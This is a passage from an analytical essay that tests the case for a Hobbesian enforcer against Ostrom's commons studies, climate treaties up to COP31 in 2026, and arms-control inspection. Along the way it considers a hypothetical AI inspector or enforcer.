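Missing enforcement better explains some of the other failures Ostrom describes. At Bodrum in Turkey, the government helped some fishers buy trawlers and then rarely enforced the rule that kept trawlers three miles offshore. In California's Mojave region, by contrast, people pumping groundwater had no agreement to enforce, because they never agreed on whether the area was one basin or several, or on who had the older rights.

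### How well the principles have held up

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) tested Ostrom's principles against later research. They coded 91 studies for how far each supported the principles. For 77 individual cases, they also recorded whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. Many case reports left out some of this information, so the totals below differ from row to row.

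| Principle | Successes among cases that met it | Successes among cases that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors are present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Sanctions are graduated | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Government does not challenge the users' right to make rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Local bodies sit within larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

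Communities with monitors did much better than those without, and the monitors' accountability to users has the strongest link to success. In one comparison that Cox and colleagues cite, the users of one Nepalese forest hired and paid their own guards and supervised how much timber people took. In another forest, the local authorities paid the guards, users had no such role, and people were taking too much by the end of the study. The evidence for graduated sanctions is weaker. Some critics say they are unnecessary where social ties are strong, and describe villages in Zimbabwe where people preferred to negotiate a consensus.

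These figures are correlations from cases that researchers happened to study, and a healthy resource may make good institutions easier to maintain. A study of 95 Indian forests found that forests with guards were in worse condition. It attributed this to villages' tendency to hire guards once a forest is in poor condition. Such comparisons cannot separate the effect of a sanction from people's reasons for adopting it.

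### Experiments with talk and fines

Laboratory experiments let the experimenter decide who can punish whom. Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner took up Hobbes's phrase in *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992). Groups of eight people repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource whose returns fell as the group put more into it. Some groups could talk but could not make binding agreements. In others, members could pay a fee to fine someone else. The table shows the share of the maximum possible gain from the resource that groups with large endowments achieved.

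| Condition | Share of maximum gain | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| Fines only | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated discussion | 73% | 73% |
| One discussion, fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, fines chosen by the group | 93% | 90% |

Fines without discussion did more harm than good, because people spent so much punishing one another. Discussion alone helped a good deal, although in theory it should have changed nothing, and Hobbes would have called the promises mere words. Combining discussion with fines worked best, especially when the group had chosen to do so. Groups that were offered the same choice but rejected fines achieved only 56 per cent. This last comparison involved few groups, and those that voted for fines may have been more willing to cooperate from the start.

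People may dislike the idea of punishment and still come to prefer a group that uses it. In a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, 84 participants played 30 rounds of a game in which they could contribute to a common fund. Before each round they chose between a group without punishment and one where members, with no outside enforcer, could give up one unit to make another member lose three. Only about a third chose the group with punishment at first. By the end, more than nine in ten had joined it and were contributing nearly everything they had, while contributions in the other group had collapsed.

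Punishment by equals can also fall on people who cooperate. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a similar game with groups of four in 16 cities and reported the results in 2008. In some cities, participants often punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, perhaps in revenge for earlier fines. This *antisocial punishment* was more common where people had less confidence in the rule of law and where norms against things like tax evasion were weaker. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from about 18 tokens out of 20 in Boston to under 6 in Athens. A Hobbesian could reasonably take these results as evidence that private sanctions work best among people who already live under a state they trust.

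Outside enforcement can weaken existing cooperation, as Juan Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis found in a 2000 experiment with villagers in rural Colombia. Groups of eight decided how much time each member would spend gathering firewood from a shared forest, knowing that heavy cutting would spoil the local water. Some groups could talk between rounds. Others faced a government-style limit and a fine for exceeding it, but each person had only a 1 in 16 chance of inspection in any round. The regulated groups held back at first, then drifted towards taking as much as they had before the rule. The groups that could talk did clearly better. The researchers concluded that the rule had crowded out the villagers' concern for one another, because people began to treat exceeding the limit as a gamble on not being inspected. The study provides little evidence about an enforcer that catches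 nearly everybody, but it suggests that a weak one can be worse than none if it replaces cooperation that was already working.

Together, the field cases and experiments support part of the second premise. Sanctions usually matter, and communities without monitoring tend to fail. But the people who share a resource can often impose sanctions themselves, so enforcement does not always require a sovereign.

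### The state in the background

Hobbes's defenders can answer that these communities were never in a state of nature. Ostrom limited her study to resources that each lay within one country and had at most about 15,000 users. A farmer in Valencia who refused to pay his fine could not raise an army, and a stranger who drove his herd onto Törbel's pasture would eventually have faced the authorities. Pennies may have been enough to enforce the local rules because a king or a canton had already settled the larger questions of violence and ownership. The experiments share this weakness, since the experimenter made sure that every fine took effect and that nobody settled a quarrel by force.

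Ostrom claims only that in the long-lasting cases she studied, no outside authority had enough presence to help enforce the rules from day to day. This leaves a role for governments, which two more of her design principles describe. An outside authority should at least let users make their own rules, and in larger systems it should be one of several layers, each handling the problems that arise at its own scale. Valencia's irrigators organise themselves at three or four levels, from the small channel upwards, and these sit inside local, regional and national government.

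On this view, the upper layers handle problems that the lower ones cannot. Ostrom accepts that Canada's open-access deep-sea fisheries needed a large public agency to restrict access. But she objects that the same government was drafting uniform rules for the whole coast, which threatened the rules villages had developed for their own inshore waters. The review's figures are consistent with this view but inconclusive. Cases in which local bodies sat within larger ones succeeded more often, but this was the weakest of the links that Cox and colleagues tested, and it fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

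Layered governance is a good answer to the claim that every shared resource needs a Leviathan. It is a weaker answer for states, because they have no layer above them. An AI enforcer might supply that layer, but Ostrom's evidence favours limiting it to hearing disputes the parties could not settle and dealing with outsiders they could not exclude. The parties would still do most of the monitoring and punishing, and the enforcer would have to answer to them.

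## Whether climate agreements fail for lack of enforcement

Climate treaties test the second premise among nearly two hundred states that, unlike Ostrom's villagers, have no government above them to fall back on. A treaty can suffer a failure of participation, when countries refuse to join or later leave, or a failure of compliance, when members break its terms. An enforcer that depends on the parties' consent can punish only a failure of compliance.

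### Ten countries and a voluntary treaty

The economist Scott Barrett has studied this difference for decades. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett starts from the fact that no third party can enforce such agreements and asks what countries can achieve when each must find it worthwhile to take part. A simple example with invented numbers shows the reasoning.

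Suppose there are ten identical countries. Cutting emissions costs a country 3.5 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. A country that cuts alone is therefore 2.5 worse off. If all ten cut, each gains 10 − 3.5 = 6.5, but a country that free-rides while the other nine cut gains 9.

| Countries that cut | Each country that cuts | Each country that does not | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
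| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 65 |

A treaty with four members is stable. If one left, the other three would each lose 0.5 by carrying on, so they would stop, and the country that left would get nothing instead of the 0.5 it gets by staying. With five members, a country that left would get 4 instead of 1.5, because the remaining four would still find it worthwhile to continue. So the fifth member leaves, and the treaty settles at four members that net 0.5 each while six outsiders get 4 each. If 190 countries faced the same costs and benefits, the stable treaty would still have only four members. Barrett's two models are more elaborate, and one lets countries interact repeatedly and renegotiate, but both imply that voluntary agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

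An enforcer can make signatories comply. If all ten countries have signed, each could gain 2.5 by cheating, so a guaranteed fine of more than 2.5 keeps them all cutting. But a country deciding whether to sign compares 6.5 inside the treaty with 9 outside, and the fine doesn't reduce the payoff from staying out. If the treaty obliges its members to cut however few of them there are, signing leaves a country 2.5 worse off whatever the others do, so no country signs, even with an enforcer.

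The countries could avoid this problem by agreeing that the treaty takes effect only when all ten have joined. A country that refuses then gets 0 instead of 9, because its refusal stops everyone else from cutting, so all ten have good reason to sign. But the clause works only if the other nine would really rather have no treaty than go ahead without the country that refuses. They could still net 5.5 each by going ahead, compared with 0 if they don't, and a country that expects them to do so will hold out for its 9. An enforcer of agreed terms could not stop the nine from signing a new treaty among themselves.

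### Kyoto, Montreal and Paris

Something like this happened with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrial countries. The United States announced that it would not ratify, and the others went ahead. Barrett (2008) recounts in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that Canada and Japan worried their industries would lose business to countries without limits. Before ratifying, they insisted on generous credit for the carbon their forests and land absorb. More countries joined as a result, but the treaty required less of them.

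Barrett argues that a climate treaty has to attract countries, get them to comply and require large cuts, all at the same time. Managing two of the three is easy. Nearly every country belonged to the 1992 Framework Convention on Climate Change, and when he wrote all of them were complying, because it did not require anyone to reduce emissions. The Kyoto Protocol set an average cut of about 5 per cent over 2008–12 for industrial countries and none for developing countries. Russia joined with a limit far above its emissions, which left it with spare allowances to sell.

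Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to bring its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but by 2005 they were about 25 per cent above it. The protocol's penalty required a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the extra cut would be measured against the country's limit for that period, and no limit could apply without the country's agreement, so it could ask for a generous one and face only what Barrett calls a "phantom" penalty. It could also miss its limit again and postpone the penalty indefinitely. Barrett thought the penalty could not deter anyone because countries had to impose it on themselves.

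Canada avoided the penalty more simply, by leaving the Kyoto Protocol. It announced its withdrawal in December 2011, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the end of the period its emissions limit covered. A harsher penalty would probably have given it more reason to leave. If a party can escape a penalty by leaving, the penalty deters it only as long as membership is worth keeping. An AI enforcer that detected every tonne of Canada's excess emissions would have had the same problem, unless the treaty had also penalized withdrawal.

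Barrett uses the World Trade Organization (WTO) as an example of working enforcement. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel. A WTO panel and the WTO's appeal body, which has since stopped functioning, both found that the tariffs broke the rules. When the United States kept them, the European Union prepared its own tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus, less than a year before a presidential election in which Florida was likely to matter. President George W. Bush dropped the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. The injured party enforced the rules itself, and neither side considered leaving the WTO, because that would have meant losing valuable access to the other members' markets.

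The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the great success among environmental treaties. It bans members from trading in those chemicals, or in products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. The threat of this ban gives countries a reason to join, and members never had to carry it out. Rich countries also paid poorer ones' compliance costs, contributing about $2.3 billion by mid-2007. Many ozone-destroying chemicals are also greenhouse gases, and according to a study Barrett cites, the protocol had already cut greenhouse gas emissions by four times the Kyoto target.

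A trade ban like Montreal's might not have been enough to make Kyoto work, because ozone, as Barrett notes, was an unusually easy problem. The damage, mainly deaths from skin cancer, was large, the substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made the old chemicals were the best placed to sell the new ones. If cutting cost 0.8 in the ten-country example instead of 3.5, each country would cut for its own sake and the treaty would not need to punish anyone. Montreal's record therefore shows that a trade threat can help when countries are already close to wanting the agreement, but it is weaker evidence about what it would take to get them off coal and oil.

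The Paris Agreement of 2015 put participation first. Each country sets its own target and is not obliged to reach it, so nearly every country could join, but an enforcer would have little to enforce. If the parties gave an enforcer the power to punish missed targets, governments would have a reason to choose targets they were sure to meet. Barrett had argued before the agreement that fixing one part of a climate treaty usually pushes the free-rider problem into another part.

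### The position at the end of 2026

The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, and Newsmax's *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (2026) reports that it is the only country to have left twice. It is also leaving the Framework Convention, effective 27 February 2027, after the year's notice the convention requires, according to the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2026). Neither withdrawal is a breach, because the United States followed the exit procedure in both treaties. An enforcer limited to agreed terms would therefore have had to allow both.

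The effect on the climate is harder to estimate. In October 2026, AP's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) covered a United Nations report that projected a hotter world than the previous year's estimate, partly because of the United States. The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026) includes an estimate that the Paris withdrawal would add 0.1°C, while current policies worldwide already lead to about 2.6°C by the end of the century. Most of the expected warming would therefore have remained even if the United States had stayed.

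The parties that remain ended their annual conference, COP31, in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026 without an overall agreement on what to do next. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected the final draft, which did not mention fossil fuels but kept references to capturing carbon. Officials from the Turkish presidency, however, told Hürriyet Daily News in *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* that Saudi Arabia had accepted a mention of fossil fuels and that the European Union had then objected to provisions on trade.

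On either account, the conference broke down over what the terms should be, and Hobbes's sword only enforces terms that the parties have already agreed on. The conference did settle narrower matters, and Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* lists decisions on carbon markets, adaptation and finance. But the programme on cutting emissions ended with no decision. The Centre for Science and Environment, a think tank in Delhi, told Down To Earth that Saudi Arabia and Russia had objected to the draft (*Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues*, 2026).

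In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, advised that states have duties to protect the climate under customary international law as well as under treaties. The customary duties bind a state whether or not it belongs to the Paris Agreement, so unlike treaty obligations, they do not end when a country withdraws. A state that breaches them may have to stop the harmful conduct and pay compensation. But an advisory opinion is not binding, and the court cannot enforce it. If an AI enforcer were to punish countries for breaching these customary duties, its authority would no longer rest on an agreement they had signed.

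### Tariffs instead of a sovereign

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to make countries join a climate agreement without any authority above them. The members of his "climate club" would all adopt at least an agreed carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from countries outside it. In a model that divided the world into 15 regions, he tried carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, hardly anyone joined. With a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent brought in almost every region. With a price of $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring everyone in, because a higher carbon price makes joining more expensive while the tariff costs outsiders the same.

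The ten-country example shows why such a club might work once it is large but struggle to get started. Suppose each member's tariff costs each outsider 0.4, and ignore any cost to the members themselves. An outsider gives up 2.5 by joining. If the club has four members, their tariffs cost the outsider only 1.6, so it stays out. If the club has seven, the tariffs cost it 2.8, so it joins, which gives the last two even more reason to join. The tariffs aren't enough to bring in the first seven, who have to coordinate some other way. Once all ten are in, a country that left would get 9 − 3.6 = 5.4 instead of 6.5. The full club is therefore a self-enforcing agreement, one that each party keeps because leaving or cheating would cost it more.

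Barrett had already raised several doubts about using trade in this way. A tariff must hurt outsiders to be effective, but the more it also hurts the members, the less anyone believes they will impose it. Outsiders may retaliate with their own tariffs. He also asked who would have the right to decide what each country owes and how severe its punishment should be. A milder version, which the European Union began to apply to some imports in 2026, charges importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods. Barrett expected such charges to protect domestic industry from competitors in countries without a carbon price, but not to solve the free-rider problem, since outsiders would still benefit from a more stable climate.

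Trade can also work against a climate agreement. According to Newsmax, the Trump administration has warned of tariffs on countries that support a carbon tax on shipping. If a large economy outside the club penalises joining by more than the club penalises staying out, countries have an incentive to stay out. A neutral judge might help with Barrett's question about who decides, for example by ruling on whether an outsider's policies were as strict as the club's. It would need no force of its own, because the members would still collect the tariffs. But it could not make them resist pressure from a bigger trading partner.

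### Thousands of alerts and few replies

The United Nations has been running something close to a trial of what monitoring can achieve without sanctions. Methane is a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from oil and gas sites, where operators can often stop it at little or no cost. The UN Environment Programme's Methane Alert and Response System searches satellite data for large leaks and tells the government and company concerned. AI already does a good part of this monitoring. UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) reports that AI tools flagged 80 to 85 per cent of the confirmed leaks before human experts reviewed them, and let analysts work through 12 to 15 times as much data.

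Most of the alerts go unanswered. In November 2024, UNEP's *Methane emissions tracking system proves its worth* (2024) reported 15 responses to 1,200 notifications, or about 1 per cent. By June 2026 the system had issued more than 5,000 alerts across 33 countries, and UNEP (2026) put the response rate at 13 per cent. A response means that someone investigated the alert and sent information back, not that anyone closed the leak. In its latest figures, from 12 November, UNEP (2026) had confirmed that operators had dealt with 46 major sources in 13 countries. Several alerts can concern the same source, so dividing 46 by 5,000 would understate the share of sources dealt with.

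The trial has had some successes. One alert led to the repair of a leak in Algeria that had gone on for decades. By November, 13 countries were responding to at least 80 per cent of their alerts, and nine of those were responding to all of them. They faced no international penalty for not responding, although UNEP publishes which countries have answered. Countries with the staff and the will to act may mainly lack information.

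For the others, the missing power may be domestic. The International Energy Agency's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* advises governments to give their officials clear legal authority to make companies reply, hand over information and fix leaks. National inspectors could use that authority without any sovereign above the state. The alert system also has no treaty limit to apply, so its alerts are not findings that anyone has broken a promise. It shows that accurate detection can be far from sufficient, but not how states would behave if they could be penalized after an alert.

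### Conflict over who pays

The strongest objection is that free riding may not be the main reason for inaction. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, argue that climate politics is mostly a fight within countries over who bears the costs. Coal companies, oil workers and drivers stand to lose from climate policy, while makers of solar panels and people exposed to floods stand to gain. On this account, whether a government acts depends on which side is stronger at home. They find that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do, and whether or not a treaty deals with free riding. They also argue that the evidence usually cited for free riding fits their explanation equally well.

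In 1988 a conference in Toronto called for a 20 per cent cut in the world's carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Barrett describes how Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to make that cut, and none of them did. He argues that they failed because cutting emissions alone costs a country a lot and brings it little. But the outcome would have been the same if industries in each country had simply lobbied harder than environmentalists.

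Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, reply that Aklin and Mildenberger test for the wrong things. Collective action models do not imply that countries will copy one another, or that they will do nothing without a treaty. In the ten-country example, a country loses 2.5 by cutting whether none of the others cut or all nine do, so it has no reason to respond to them. If one country also valued the cleaner air in its own cities at 3, it would gain 4 from a cut that cost 3.5, and would cut even if no one else did. Free riding would then lead to too little action rather than none. This saves the theory, but a theory that allows for so many patterns is hard to test by watching which governments act.

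Some cases suggest that both explanations are partly right. In 2007 the European Union committed to cutting its emissions by 20 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020, and offered 30 per cent if the United States and other industrial countries would match it. Aklin and Mildenberger's account fits the 20 per cent commitment, which did not depend on other countries. The offer to go further looks like an attempt to solve a collective action problem. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation* links domestic and international politics. Fossil fuel producers bear concentrated costs, so they lobby against climate policy or pass the costs on to consumers, and the result among states is a collective action problem in which most defect.

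American policy is harder to explain by free riding. The United States joined the Paris Agreement, left it, rejoined and left again within about a decade. Its potential gains from other countries' cuts cannot have shifted back and forth that quickly, but the party in the White House did. Germany may offer a smaller example. In *Weltklimakonferenz endet*, the campaign group Deutsche Umwelthilfe accuses the country's economy minister of pushing through a two-year delay to European methane rules in the same week that its environment minister was arguing for methane cuts in Antalya. The group is not neutral, but a theory of domestic conflict would predict the kind of split it describes.

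If domestic conflict is the larger cause, an enforcer would do less good than the second premise claims, though it might still do some. Foreign penalties can change who wins political fights at home, as happened when the threat to Florida's citrus growers gave them a reason to oppose the steel tariffs. A climate penalty aimed at exporters could turn some of them into supporters of emission cuts. It could also anger voters and strengthen candidates who promise to leave the treaty.

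## Whether an enforcer could stop an arms race

A government can usually delay cutting its emissions without immediate danger, but it may not feel safe delaying a weapon that a rival is building. As with the two herders, a trustworthy report that the rival has stopped may be enough to end the race if each side is building out of fear, but not if each side hopes to get ahead.

### Fear and temptation

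*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses the term "security dilemma" for the problem that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A homeowner can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors. But before the First World War, Britain wanted a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, British leaders correctly saw it as a weapon aimed at them, but they often overlooked how threatening their own navy looked to Germany.

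Two states in this position may both prefer mutual disarmament to any other outcome, in which case they are playing an assurance game. If each would rather be the only one armed, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. One way to tell is to ask whether a government would still build the weapon if it knew that its rival never would. Governments do not always ask this. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about a possible railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, and it recommended building without mentioning the possibility that neither would.

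The answer also depends on how quickly the rival can respond. A state that arms alone gains little if its rival notices and catches up within a year, so a fast response can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Jervis argues that states cooperate more easily when they can survive being cheated for a while, because they can wait for clear evidence before they react. Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought their country had that margin of safety, but supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first.

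Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, doubts that a pure assurance game would cause much trouble between two states, since they could solve it by talking. Jervis gives a reason to be less confident, which is that leaders cannot bind their successors. Even a government that inspects its rival perfectly learns only what the rival has now, and the rival may want something different in ten years.

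### Promises that nobody can rely on

Fearon says states face a commitment problem when they cannot reach a bargain they would all prefer to war because at least one of them would have a reason to break it. In his example, each of two gunslingers would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Hobbes's warning that promise-breakers lose their allies would not deter them, because a gunslinger who kills the other has nobody left to fear.

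Take again two states that dispute territory worth 100 and would each lose 10 by fighting. If whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.7, attacking is worth 60. A peaceful division would have to give each state at least 60, and there is only 100 to divide. If the first attacker's chance is only 0.55, attacking is worth 45, and any division between 45–55 and 55–45 is safe. In general, Fearon shows that no peace can enforce itself when

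*p*<sub>f</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub> > *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>,

where *p*<sub>f</sub> is a state's chance of winning if it attacks first, *p*<sub>s</sub> its chance if it is attacked, and the *c* terms are the two sides' costs of war as shares of what they are fighting over. In the dangerous case above, 0.4 is greater than 0.2. An enforcer that was certain to impose a penalty of more than 10 on whoever attacked first would make an equal division safe again.

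This is the best theoretical case for a sheriff over states, but Fearon doubts that history offers a pure example. European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, but even they did not reason that one side would always want to attack, and they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. Fearon thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages leave fewer bargains that both sides would keep, which makes wars with other causes harder to avoid.

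### Why inspections are rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states worried about cheating seldom let inspectors in, because inspections thorough enough to detect cheating also expose a state to attack. Inspectors must therefore see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would gain more from using what they learn than from keeping the agreement.

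A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how this can rule out any agreement. Suppose a state that arms in secret has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding before anyone can react. Success is worth 100 to it and the attempt uses resources worth 5, so cheating gains it 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15 on average. If it succeeds or is caught, it loses the benefits of the agreement, which are worth 30. If inspectors catch an unfinished attempt with probability *τ*, the state's expected loss is (0.2 + 0.8*τ*) × 30, or 6 + 24*τ*. This loss exceeds the gain of 15 only if *τ* is above 0.375. But if inspections that catch more than 30 per cent of unfinished attempts would also reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile, no agreement is possible.

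Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded in 2003. According to Coe and Vaynman, it had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It obstructed inspectors mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both concealed the weapons programmes and protected him. He had good reason to worry, since the United States was trying to get him overthrown and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

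Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited their large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could see it. The same powers never agreed to limit armies and air forces, and such limits would have needed inspectors. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how small its stocks of war material were, a condition the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

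Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. They do not show that this trade-off caused all of that arming, and other scholars give more weight to domestic politics. But the theory explains well why some agreements with inspections succeeded and others failed, and a stronger punisher would not remove the obstacle it identifies.

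### An inspector that answers in one word

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party might avoid the trade-off by seeing everything and revealing only whether a state had complied. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of that range, used a similar idea on a small scale. The United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised it could not accept them at its own secret sites. Its negotiators later devised a sensor for a missile factory that showed whether a missile leaving the site was banned, without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

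An AI inspector could extend this to places too complicated for a single sensor. It might read a base's records and watch its cameras, then delete everything except its verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant". Britain could have shown that its forces were within a limit without revealing how far below it they were. Saddam might even have let such a machine into his palaces, provided he trusted it not to reveal his location to the Americans.

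That trust would be hard to establish. Coe and Vaynman warn that a state may think the third party is biased, or expect an enemy to penetrate it. The inspected state would want to search the machine for hidden transmitters, and its rival would want proof that the search had not changed how the machine worked. Publishing the design would help only if both sides could confirm that the machine inside the base matched it.

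One-word answers can still reveal secrets. If a rival can pick any number and ask whether a base has more missiles than that, ten answers are enough to identify the exact number among 1,024 possibilities, because each answer halves the range. The parties could prevent this by fixing the questions in the treaty. Responding to the answer "not compliant" is a harder problem. The accused government will probably deny it, and other governments will want evidence before they risk a war, but the inspector has promised to keep the evidence secret. An AI that imposed the penalty itself would not need to convince them, but the parties would have to trust it with the power to punish them as well as with their secrets.

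AI might also help by making inspectors unnecessary. American–Soviet arms talks failed in 1964, but similar talks, SALT I, later succeeded. Coe and Vaynman attribute that success to satellites that let each side count the other's missiles. AI tools that already find methane leaks in satellite images could presumably help find missile launchers. But a government that can find every mobile launcher can also target them, so better surveillance may increase the advantage of striking first.

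### Catching a cheater in time

An enforcer can stop a cheater only if

detection time + response time < breakout time,

where breakout time is how long the cheater needs to gain a decisive advantage. The response includes judging the case and making the penalty work, so a verdict on paper does not stop the clock.

| Breakout | Detection | Response | Enforcer finishes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
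| 12 months | 3 months | 6 months | Month 9 | 3 months to spare |
| 6 months | 3 months | 6 months | Month 9 | 3 months too late |
| 6 months | Immediate | 6 months | Month 6 | Just too late |
| 6 months | 3 months | 2 months | Month 5 | 1 month to spare |

An enforcer that takes six months to respond to cheating may be adequate for a weapon with a breakout time of a year. If the breakout time falls to six months, the same enforcer cannot stop a cheater in time, even if inspectors detect the cheating at once.

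Whether inspectors discover a secret programme in time to stop it also depends on luck. If they have a 30 per cent chance of discovering it each month, and a response takes six months, they must discover a twelve-month programme within its first six months. The chance of that is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88 per cent. If the programme takes only eight months, they have two months to discover it, and the chance falls to 51 per cent.

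The terms of an agreement can make breakout slower. Interwar governments could not do this for air forces without giving up something valuable, because factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. Until a country made that switch, an honest inspector would have reported that it was complying. A limit on weapons that are slow and conspicuous to build, such as battleships, gives an enforcer more time.

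Responding to a violation often takes longer than detecting it. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty in 2014 but did not leave the treaty until 2019. NIPP (2026), a publication sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. An automatic enforcer would act without delay, which would help against a real cheater but be disastrous if the accusation were false, as it was with Iraq in 2003.

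The timing condition applies when an enforcer has to stop the cheater, but some agreements can work without meeting that condition. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring is perfect and gives away no military advantage, two states can make a deal however slow the response to cheating would be. If one cheats, the other sees it immediately, and both return to the race they would have run without the deal. This works only if keeping the agreement hasn't made the honest state less able to race.

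### Treaties with and without inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their stocks and admit inspectors. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a secret weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

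Inspections probably explain only part of this difference. Germs are easier to hide than stocks of nerve gas, and vaccines require many of the same materials as biological weapons. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general problem that states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of biological inspections, arguing that it would endanger defence and commercial secrets and still fail to catch cheats.

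Syria is one of the clearest cases for the Hobbesian argument, because inspectors found that it had broken an agreement and nobody with enough power was willing to act on the finding. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up the weapons it had declared. Investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017, and the convention's members responded in 2021 by suspending its voting rights.

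New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, failed in another way. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to its main limits while the two countries negotiated, and President Donald Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

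Two days after New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months in the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*, however, says that for the first time since the 1970s the United States and Russia have no formal limits, no tacit understandings and no negotiations on new ones. It explains that Washington does not want to limit its arsenal while China expands its own, and will accept a new agreement only if China joins. China, whose arsenal is smaller, has resisted.

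Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association calls this useful but "woefully insufficient". It notes that the three countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

An AI enforcer might have penalised Russia for suspending the transparency measures, if the treaty had authorised it to. But it could not have kept an expired treaty in force or made China sign a new one. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* likewise argues that both sides must be open to an agreement before anyone can work out how to enforce it, and that today they do not seem to be. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) introduces a book by Vaynman arguing that the uncertainty created by new leaders or unrest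 at home can make arms control possible.

### The race to build advanced AI

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post applying Fearon's theory to AI, argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. If superintelligence would give its owner a permanent and decisive lead, states are in the position of the gunslingers, and knowing that a rival has paused would make them more tempted to continue. But if developers mostly fear losing control of their own systems and keep going because others do, trustworthy information could help a lot.

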